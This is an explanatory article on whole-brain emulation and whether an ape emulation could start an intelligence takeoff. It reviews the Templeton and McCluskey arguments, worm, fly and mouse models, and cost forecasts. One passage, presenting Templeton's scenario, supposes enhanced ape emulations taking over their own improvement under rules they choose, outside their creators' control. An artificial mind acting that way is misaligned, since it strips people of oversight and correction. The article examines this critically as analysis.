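# Whole-brain emulation: which organism is emulated first, and what that means for takeoff speed

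## What emulation and takeoff are, and why an ape might come first

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model. If the copy is good enough, it would behave as the original did. Many writers call the process uploading and the copy an upload.

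Most of the literature is about emulating humans. A smaller part starts from the fact that researchers try new procedures on animals before trying them on people. If they do the same with emulation, the first software mind able to grow past human intelligence might begin as a copy of an ape.

### What an emulation needs

The standard plan for the technology is still Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from a workshop in Oxford. Technicians first scan a dead brain by fixing it chemically, slicing it very thinly and imaging every slice, probably with an electron microscope. Most workshop participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and identifies each neuron's type. The resulting map of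 neurons and synapses is called a connectome. Finally, modellers add equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and a computer large enough to hold the whole model runs it.

The copy also needs a physical or virtual body and some surroundings. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) thought a human upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though crude fingers and eyes might be enough for it to write novels or do mathematics. An ape would presumably be harder to satisfy with such a limited body.

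A connectome shows which neurons connect, but gives little information about how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. For that reason Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, rank recording the activity of living brains alongside mapping dead ones. Plasticity, meaning the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers, is harder still to capture. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the problem by timescale. Biophysicists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over hours, or how new ones form over days and weeks. High-resolution scans destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to watch the same synapse change. Most current models hold the synapses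 fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot learn, so it is useless as the starting point for a mind that is supposed to get smarter.

In principle, a brain could be emulated without a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares uploading to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious. They think modellers need to know the low-level parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but also need to understand enough higher-level function to tell which data matter and whether the copy is working. Emulation is feasible only if there is a level of detail below which a summary of the machinery is enough. Workshop participants mostly placed that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside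 the cell.

The word emulation comes from computing and has a stricter sense than simulation. Suppose that a brain's state at time t is x(t), that its next state depends on the present one and on its inputs I by some rule f, and that its outward behaviour O depends on its state by another rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation of a brain as a system that produces the same behaviour as the brain, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and starting state. An emulation must also follow the same rule as the brain for moving from one internal state to the next, though its states may be labelled differently. Brains are very probably chaotic, so tiny errors grow and an exact match cannot last. The practical standard is therefore an error smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

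Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the person's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a memory, whereas an emulation of the person would either recall the event or report that it could not.

An emulation can also succeed to different degrees. At the lower end of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, it shows generic brain activity such as sleeping and waking. Higher up, it has the full behaviour and learning capacity of its species. Higher still, it keeps the memories and skills of one individual, so that people who knew the original could recognise it in the copy. For a takeoff, a chimpanzee emulation that learned as chimpanzees do would be enough, even if it didn't reproduce a particular individual.

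### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far above it, and takeoff speed is how long the passage lasts. The usual vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose fourth chapter *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, summarises. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A few weeks falls between the bands and sits more naturally with the fast cases.) Bostrom models the process with one relation:

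rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, engineers supply this effort. Crossover is the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and after that each gain can speed up the next. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. The relation alone does not show this, because it is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything without numbers. The guide's author lays out Bostrom's case in ten steps and does not think it holds.

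Takeoff is measured from human level. A chimpanzee emulation would start below that, so it would have to improve to human level before takeoff could begin. Nearly all of the effort in this earlier stage would come from people, unless an ape can do research on its own brain. The length of this stage and the speed of the takeoff are separate quantities. A project could spend thirty years bringing a chimpanzee emulation up to human level and then see it advance far beyond that in a week, or it could reach human level in a year and find that further progress is slow.

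### Two meanings of "first"

The first brain of any kind to be emulated will almost certainly be a small animal's. The roadmap's milestones run from a simple creature such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, to a snail or an insect, then to a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to prove its methods on worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies before it attempts mammals. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also treats smaller animals as the way to a human emulation, which it puts a few decades off. Even small animals have not been emulated yet. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

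The question can also mean which emulation will be the first that could start a takeoff, and this is the version that matters for takeoff speed. An emulated worm would be a triumph for biology but would still have only a worm's abilities. To start a takeoff, an emulation has to be able to learn, and there has to be a practicable route from it to human level. A human emulation would qualify immediately, a mouse emulation may never qualify, and whether an ape emulation would qualify is disputed. If the first emulated brain is a worm's and the first one capable of a takeoff is a person's, the fact that an animal was emulated first hardly matters for takeoff.

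Ordinary AI might also arrive before emulation. The "first" in Hanson's title means before anyone writes human-level AI from scratch, and he offered his scenario for a world where that is very hard. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will probably arrive within five to ten years, with human emulation following about a year later at best. In that case, takeoff would not begin with an emulated brain of any species. The argument about apes therefore mostly applies to a world where AI stalls, or where governments hold it back while neuroscience continues.

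### Templeton's "open source" ape

The argument goes back to Brad Templeton, then chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Templeton (2001), in *If we are lucky, our pets may keep us as pets*, leaned slightly towards uploading over AI as the route to greater-than-human minds, because copying a brain takes only low-level knowledge. For example, a hardware engineer who understands only transistors and logic gates can build a computer and make it play chess by copying a chess program onto it. Boing Boing's *Brad Templeton speculates on post-human* (2002) reprinted the essay's central passage. The Foresight Institute's notice *Templeton: "Open source ape" may become first AI* called the case plausible, though Templeton was a senior associate of the institute.

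He first notes that scientists experiment on animals years before they experiment on people, because ethics and often the law demand it. He concludes that they would emulate simple animals, work up to the chimpanzee and the bonobo, and copy an ape several years before a human. "Of this I am fairly certain", he writes. He thinks the same would apply to copying the brains of dead people. Many would regard the copy as a human being with rights, so nobody would be allowed to make one until the process had worked repeatedly on apes.

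Once a copy acts, thinks and remembers like the original chimpanzee, Templeton expects its makers to publish the software, perhaps for free, as an "open source" ape for anyone to experiment on. Something similar has now happened on a small scale with a fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 3 September 2026) presented a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Within eleven days, Mineault described hobbyists who had connected it to a robot and to the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. He found that in most of the demonstrations whose source he could locate, the connectome was not running a full loop from sensation to movement. Templeton was right that a release would attract many experimenters, but it is less clear that they improve anything.

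Templeton says that even if a human emulation is available at the same time as an ape emulation, moral and legal limits will restrict what anyone may do to it, and the limits on the ape will be much looser. His argument therefore needs a period when people may freely alter the ape emulation but not the human one. That period could continue for many years after the first human emulation, so the argument does not strictly need a long gap between the first ape and human emulations.

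Experimenters would then alter the ape copy in the ways that humans differ from chimpanzees. Templeton cites the 98% of DNA that the two species share and argues that the chimpanzee brain has every component of the human brain, though humans have more of some structures and larger, better-connected versions of others. Experimenters would enlarge those structures in the working copy, see what happens, and graft in information from human brain scans where it is available. This is the weakest part of the essay. We can't infer much from shared components about how hard it is to turn one arrangement of them into the other, and a human brain takes many years of childhood to develop its arrangement. The grafting is also odd, because human scans good enough to graft from are a large part of what human emulation requires, so by that stage little except the law would prevent it.

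Speed is supposed to let experimenters succeed without knowing in advance which changes work. If the copies run much faster than biological brains, experimenters could try a thousand variations, each lasting years of the ape's time, in perhaps one day. Running two years in a day is about 730 times normal speed, so a thousand such runs at once would take as much computing as emulating 730,000 ape brains at normal speed. Templeton gives no estimate of when anyone could afford that.

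Templeton thinks the result would "quite quickly" be a mind at human level or beyond. It might need rearing by human parents, and it might well be a hybrid that includes conventional AI software (he mentions Vernor Vinge's 1966 story of a chimpanzee linked to a computer). The enhanced apes would then take over the research into their own enhancement, under whatever ethical rules they choose. Bostrom later called this kind of transition crossover. Templeton declines to predict how the apes would treat people. They might feel indebted to their creators, hate them, or put humans through the same process.

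### McCluskey's bonobos

For years the idea drew little analysis. Peter McCluskey's *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), a short blog post, called for more and gave numbers, which Templeton had not. McCluskey considers a scenario in which an uploaded bonobo takes one to ten years to reach human-level ability. He calls this plausible, but says he chose it more to illustrate a risk that people could reduce than because of any argument that it is likely. He estimates at least a 20% chance that such a mind, once at human level, would improve at least as fast as a human who uploaded later.

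McCluskey's 20% figure is conditional on somebody having emulated a bonobo and raised it to human level. It is about how the bonobo's later progress would compare with a human upload's, whatever that turns out to be, so it is not the probability of an ape takeoff. If human uploads improve slowly, a bonobo could match them without a fast takeoff. The figure is a judgement that McCluskey does not derive from anything.

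He offers two considerations in its favour. First, bonobo minds seem to him about as general-purpose as human ones, with nearly human language ability. His example is Kanzi, a bonobo famous for learning to communicate with symbols. Second, an emulation can probably connect to other software easily, which should let it learn skills faster than a biological animal does. The most concrete evidence against it, in his view, is the modest correlation between IQ and brain size in people. If size matters even a little among humans, a bonobo's much smaller brain may limit what its emulation can do. It may also be hard to add neurons to an existing mind in a useful way.

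McCluskey's mechanism is also more modest than Templeton's, relying on small changes. Owners could make many copies of the smartest emulations, vary a few of them slightly and repeat, as breeders do. They could also run the copies on faster hardware and expose them to social pressures like those he credits with the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. He doubts that biological intelligence is simple enough for a mouse emulation to teach researchers how to build human-level AI soon afterwards, as some people worry it would. That approach, now called neuromorphic AI, uses principles learned from brains without copying any particular brain.

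The obvious reasons for uploading a bonobo are medical research and practice for human uploading, and neither gives the owner much incentive to make it smarter. McCluskey suggests that armed forces, game companies looking for interesting characters, and financial firms looking for patterns in data might want a smarter one. He doesn't think any of these is especially likely, but he thinks the small chances add up. He would prefer that some humans be uploaded before any bonobo becomes superhuman, and he discusses a few ways to make that happen.

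The danger McCluskey describes depends on a long gap between bonobo and human uploading. He expects one only if law and ethics hold human uploading back, out of concern for the volunteers or fear that uploads would drive down wages. Technology would not cause a long gap, because an ape's brain has roughly a third of the volume of a human's, so whoever can scan and run an ape's brain is most of the way to doing the same with a human's. This reasoning fits less well with his claim that mice are a much smaller worry because few technical obstacles separate a mouse emulation from a bonobo emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the human brain as about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, which makes an ape's about 800 times the size of a mouse's. Mouse emulations could therefore exist for a long time before ape emulations do. McCluskey admits that people around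 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety group, worry about mice more than he does, and that he has no strong evidence against their view.

In an online discussion about slowing the progress of computer chips, one commenter proposed uploading a smaller brain, such as a crow's or a mouse's, and setting it to improve itself. A reply pointed out that only groups of humans are known to improve themselves in the relevant way, so it is uncertain whether even a single human upload could. Another participant answered that any mammal already improves itself by learning, and that people might extend this by gradually adding cortex to the copy without understanding how it works. These last two participants meant different things by self-improvement. In the strict sense, an emulation improves itself when it raises its abilities by its own work, which a mouse is not doing if its owners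 keep enlarging its cortex.

### What would have to be true

Behind the story of the ape there are several separate claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Somebody emulates an ape, or another animal with a suitable mind, before anybody emulates a human.
2. There follows a period, of years and not just months, in which people may experiment freely on the animal copy and not on a human one.
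3. Changes that experimenters are able to find can raise an animal mind to human level.
4. Somebody has the motive and the skill to make those changes, whether that is an owner, a crowd of hobbyists or the emulation itself.
5. The climb to human level finishes before human emulations or ordinary AI get there, and improvement beyond that level is fast.
6. The mind that results still has an ape's motivations, such as fear, play, attachment and status, or else the process of modification has replaced them with something that nobody chose.

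The values do not affect whether a takeoff happens, but they largely determine what it would mean for people. The other five claims must all hold for an ape to start a fast takeoff. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. They are not independent, because a long legal delay to human emulation would also give experimenters more time to find the changes that work.

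## Attempts to emulate worms, flies and mice

Nobody has yet emulated a worm, let alone the ape that an ape takeoff would require. Researchers have built connectome-based models, which are simulations that take their wiring from a connectome and use assumed or fitted values for the rest. Some of these models work surprisingly well on a narrow range of tasks, but they are easy to overrate because a simulated animal can move convincingly for reasons that have little to do with its brain.

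The table shows how far mapping and recording have progressed for four well-studied animals. The figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the newest fly maps added.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80% |
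| Adult fruit fly | About 166,700, with nerve cord | Complete, for a male and a female | Only part of the brain at single-neuron detail |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |

Even the best of these recordings are slow. Most use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active. This method usually gives one to thirty readings a second, too few to record individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal.

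### The worm

White and colleagues published the first worm connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand through printed images. They pieced it together from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, no one has emulated the worm, mainly because the map leaves out most of how a neuron responds to its inputs. Many worm neurons respond in a graded way and never spike, and physiologists have measured the electrical properties of only a few.

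Worm neurons also signal by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells with which the releasing neuron shares no synapse. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as one would predict from the anatomy. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

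The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described a modular engine that joins simulated neurons to a soft simulated body, so that anyone can add better data. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version described in 2018, its neurons sent commands to the body and received no sensory feedback. Learning and steering towards food were still goals. The modellers had so few measurements of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, that they borrowed values from other species.

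BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings interacting in a closed loop. It models 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does. When the team removed the simulated synapses or gap junctions, the worm moved forward less well, so its movement depends partly on the network's connections. However, the team had adjusted the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Other settings might have matched the recordings equally well, so the match is only weak evidence that the mechanism is right. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour.

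Simeon and colleagues tried a different approach that doesn't use the wiring. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how the error shrank as they added data. Even with that much data, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

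Progress on emulating the worm has been slow partly because of neglect, which makes it a weaker sign that larger brains will be hard to emulate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every worm neuron responds to its inputs by systematically perturbing the neurons, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Until somebody does this, the failure to emulate a worm is better evidence that measurements are missing than that emulation is impossible.

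### A fly brain with one fitted number

The fly has some 550 times as many neurons as the worm, yet the most successful whole-brain model so far is of a fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult female's brain. They treated every neuron as an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Such a unit adds up its inputs as a voltage that leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires a spike and resets. For neuron i:

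dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ increases by wⱼᵢ whenever neuron j fires

Here v is the voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts and triggers a spike at −45, and g is the input from other neurons. The constant T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. The weight w is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i multiplied by a constant, W_syn. The weight is positive if neuron j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The team judged this from software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter.

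The team fitted only one number, W_syn, which is 0.275 millivolts. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the team chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would bring a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at nearly the same time.

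The team then activated and silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with those from living flies, in which light can switch genetically modified neurons on or off. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and the model correctly predicted that eight could trigger feeding. It also predicted that one group of taste neurons, which biologists had thought might attract flies to weak salt, would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. The team then tested this in living flies and found the same effect.

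The wiring matters to these results. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the team randomly shuffled the strengths.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of their model's 164 predictions agreed with experiment. Most were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether activating a certain type of neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis. A single screen of 106 cell types supplied 106 of the predictions, and the model got 101 of those right. But only 14 of the 106 types had any effect in living flies, so always answering "no" would have scored 87%. On the other 58 predictions the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted number. These results show that the model can find the right neurons in two well-studied circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae, but not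 how closely the activity of the whole simulated brain resembles a fly's. The team also warns that the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

No neuron in the model fires until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect because there is no activity to suppress. The team thinks this may be why the model missed the role of one inhibitory cell type in feeding. It missed another that seems to act through neuropeptides. The model omits neuropeptides, gap junctions and internal states such as hunger. Its weights also never change, so repeated tastes of sugar don't alter how the simulated brain responds.

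### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. Human Progress's *The first multi behavior brain upload* reproduces part of the launch text, which gives the accuracy of Shiu's brain model as 95%. That figure matches only the model's score on the screen of 106 cell types.

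Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, and activity spreads through the simulated connectome. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into simple instructions to go forward, turn, groom or feed. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses in the next loop.

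The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation with 87 joints. Eon slightly modified its walking controllers, which had already been trained to imitate how real flies walk. One simulated neuron sets the forward speed and two others set the steering, and the controllers turn these commands into leg movements. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord do this, but Eon's system has no nerve cord. It also reads only a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000.

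Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly firing rates affect speed or turning. They also connected a separate model of the fly's visual system, but they call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, and it shows why the video is poor evidence of an upload. The body can already walk, groom and feed, so almost any controller that triggers these behaviours at the right times will make it look like a fly. A few rules (groom if dusty, eat on reaching sugar, otherwise walk towards the taste) in place of the whole brain model would probably produce a similar video.

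Eon's simulated fly can't learn, because the weights in its brain model and the links between that model and the body are fixed. Eon lists plasticity, learning and hormonal changes among the things that are largely missing. Living flies do learn. For example, males that a female has rejected remember it and change how they court.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports criticism from Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was better than a random one. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its technical account, Eon also warns against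 treating the results as proof that wiring alone can produce the fly's full range of behaviour. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about whether the company should have used the word "upload".

### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a preprint that tests Turaga's point. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. The body sent sensory signals to the worm network, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase its reward. The resulting "digital sphinx" learned to walk, although worms have no legs.

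Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who did not take part, told The Transmitter that this is possible because even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for deep learning to find patterns in it and map them onto legs. A powerful trained component between the connectome and the body can therefore make up for a connectome that is wrong. The simulated animal would probably walk whether its wiring came from a fly, came from a worm or was random, so its walking is almost no evidence about the wiring. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot* describes a walking robot steered by a simulated worm nervous system, but being steered this way does not make the robot a worm.

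Cowley suggests giving a randomly wired network the same training, as a control, to see if it does as well. Shiu and colleagues ran a similar check on their brain model by shuffling the connection strengths, which makes their 2024 paper much better evidence than the 2026 video.

The sphinx does not prove that the brain model in Eon's fly contributes nothing, and the two systems differ in some ways. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, whereas Eon says the controllers were trained by imitation and the links were chosen by hand. In both accounts, the controllers provide the ability to walk.

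### The male fly and the video games

Eon's brain model used a connectome without the nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a connectome of a male fly that includes both brain and nerve cord on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. An earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts the number of synaptic connections at 125 million and calls the map the largest of any brain so far by number of neurons. Even with AI to trace the cells, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Greg Jefferis, who helped lead the project, told HHMI Janelia that the map lets researchers get "from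 eyes to legs in one go".

A comparable map of a female, with around 160,000 neurons, had appeared in June. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports that the researchers who made the map found that local circuits in the relevant parts of the body control many behaviours, without a central hub in the brain. If so, a model of the brain alone would lack much of the circuitry that controls a fly's behaviour.

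The trend of connecting the male fly's wiring map to video games began with Evan Sinclair Smith, a Georgia Tech graduate student who showed a Minecraft version on 5 September, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Events in the game feed into the simulated neurons, whose activity influences whether the fly takes off, grooms or looks for food. Participants said they had combined the wiring with rules they designed themselves and had not copied a consciousness. In the Doom version, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). Bentley's *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (2026) covers the Doom version, along with Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

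The demonstrations that Mineault cites as lacking a full loop from sensation to movement show the same weakness that the sphinx exposes. The Beat Saber version is overtrained on one piece of music and fails on others, as its creator acknowledged. It also makes little use of what the fly is supposed to see. Some projects put a very flexible trained controller on top of the connectome. Others use backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial neural networks, to adjust the connectome until the output is right. In both cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He considers getting an intact connectome to run the full loop a research-grade problem.

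Mineault also points out that fly brains are very similar from one individual to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of the function of mammalian cortex comes from learning. This makes the fly a favourable case for a model built from wiring and identical neurons. The same approach would probably work less well for a chimpanzee, because much of what a chimpanzee can do depends on synaptic strengths acquired over years of experience.

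### Zebrafish and mice

The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate with a transparent body, so researchers can record activity in most of its brain and then map the same brain's wiring after death. ZAPBench, a public dataset and benchmark, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. A model trained directly on the video, without wiring data, predicts the next moments of activity fairly well but predicts later activity less accurately, especially in a situation absent from its training.

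Using one fish, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a small brain circuit that holds the eyes in position, and built a very simple model from the synapse counts. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons follow eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. Wiring can therefore reveal function in a vertebrate too, at least in a circuit with one well-understood job.

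In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and structure from the same larval zebrafish. They also expect to publish, with Harvard, the first dataset to cover neural structure and molecular type across an entire vertebrate brain. A fully checked wiring map is not yet available. Once it is, modellers can try to predict a vertebrate's recorded brain activity from its own connectome, which nobody has yet been able to do for a whole brain.

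The same team helped map part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, an electric fish. The researchers combined that map with other data to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. The model covers one circuit, but it is a rare case of researchers using a connectome to help explain how synapses change.

The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses among some 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain.

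Without a full map, the largest models of rodent brains rely on educated guesses about wiring. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and inferred the connections mainly from where the branches of simulated cells pass close to each other. The simulated activity resembled that of living cortex in several respects, but critics such as Frégnac object that the wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense. The model could not be a copy of any particular rat. Wang and colleagues (2025) did not model wiring and instead trained a deep network on recordings from the mouse visual cortex. The network predicts how individual neurons respond to films it was not trained on, and researchers can adapt it to a new mouse without retraining its core. It simulates the responses of one brain region very well but is still far from an emulation of a mouse.

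Researchers could map a whole mouse brain with enough money and time. Recording its neurons' activity is much harder, because brain tissue scatters light and current microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record every neuron at once. This is one reason they want to start with small animals, in which modellers could learn how structure determines function before applying those rules to mammals. An ape emulation would depend on the same plan, but an ape's brain is hundreds of times larger than a mouse's, and far fewer apes are available for experiments.

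### Tests that an emulation should pass

The field has no agreed standard for a successful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Eon says it is drafting its own framework. The sphinx suggests that a model with the wrong wiring should fail any such standard.

One good test of an emulation is whether it predicts recorded activity across the whole brain in situations that the modellers did not use for fitting. No animal's model passes. The best predictions for the worm and the zebrafish come from networks that ignore the wiring, and these predictions soon lose accuracy. The mouse results cover only part of the cortex. The fly comes closest on a related test, predicting what happens when an experimenter activates or silences particular neurons. Shiu's model does this well for feeding and grooming, but it can't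 reproduce the background activity of a resting fly because its neurons stay silent until stimulated.

The learning test matters most for a takeoff. The experimenter would train the emulation in the same way as the animal and compare their progress. Suitable tasks exist even for the simplest species. Worms learn to associate smells with food, and zebrafish larvae learn to avoid places where they have received shocks. No whole-brain model of any of the four animals passes this test.

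Reproducing an individual's memories is harder still. To test this, a team would teach something to one animal but not to its sibling, scan both brains, and check that only the trained animal's emulation remembers it. Nobody has done this with any species. An easier first test would use the turning preferences of flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and they keep that preference for days. A team could record which way a fly prefers to turn, map its brain, and see whether the emulation turns the same way.

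## Forecasts of the order of species and the gap before humans

Nobody has emulated an animal yet, so the order of species can only be forecast. Nearly all forecasters put small animals first and humans last. An ape takeoff also requires an ape to be emulated near the end of the sequence, followed by a period of years in which people can experiment on the ape emulation but not on a human one. Most forecasts go directly from the mouse to the human, without an ape in between.

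### From fly to mouse to human

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary that accompanies Zanichelli and colleagues' report, reports that a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly and 10,000 times the brain volume. It puts a human brain at about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. Volume determines how long the microscopes must run. The size of each neuron determines how long people spend correcting the software's tracing of it. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts this at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

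The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For rodents, checking alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for roughly $1 billion would require the total cost per neuron to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human checking. Schons now thinks one may be possible in about five years for $100 million. Laboratories can expand brain tissue to twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. They can also tag neurons with protein "barcodes" that give each its own colour. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER reduces the human checking about eightyfold.

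The table combines the summary's ratios with Schons's estimates.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (fly = 1) | 1 | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Wiring map, once software does the checking | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | Low hundreds of millions | About $100 billion |
| First emulation | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions |
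| Date of first emulation | 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |

Schons estimates that the first human wiring map would cost $100 billion, multiplying the mouse figure by about 1,000 at today's equipment prices, yet he expects the whole human emulation to cost only tens of billions. Both estimates can hold only if prices fall a good deal in between. He calls his dates optimistic and makes the later ones conditional on success with a fly or fish. His error bars allow for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which extends the human date to the end of the century.

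The Allen Institute also expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years. This is hardly independent support, since the institute's article covers the same project and one of its researchers co-wrote the report.

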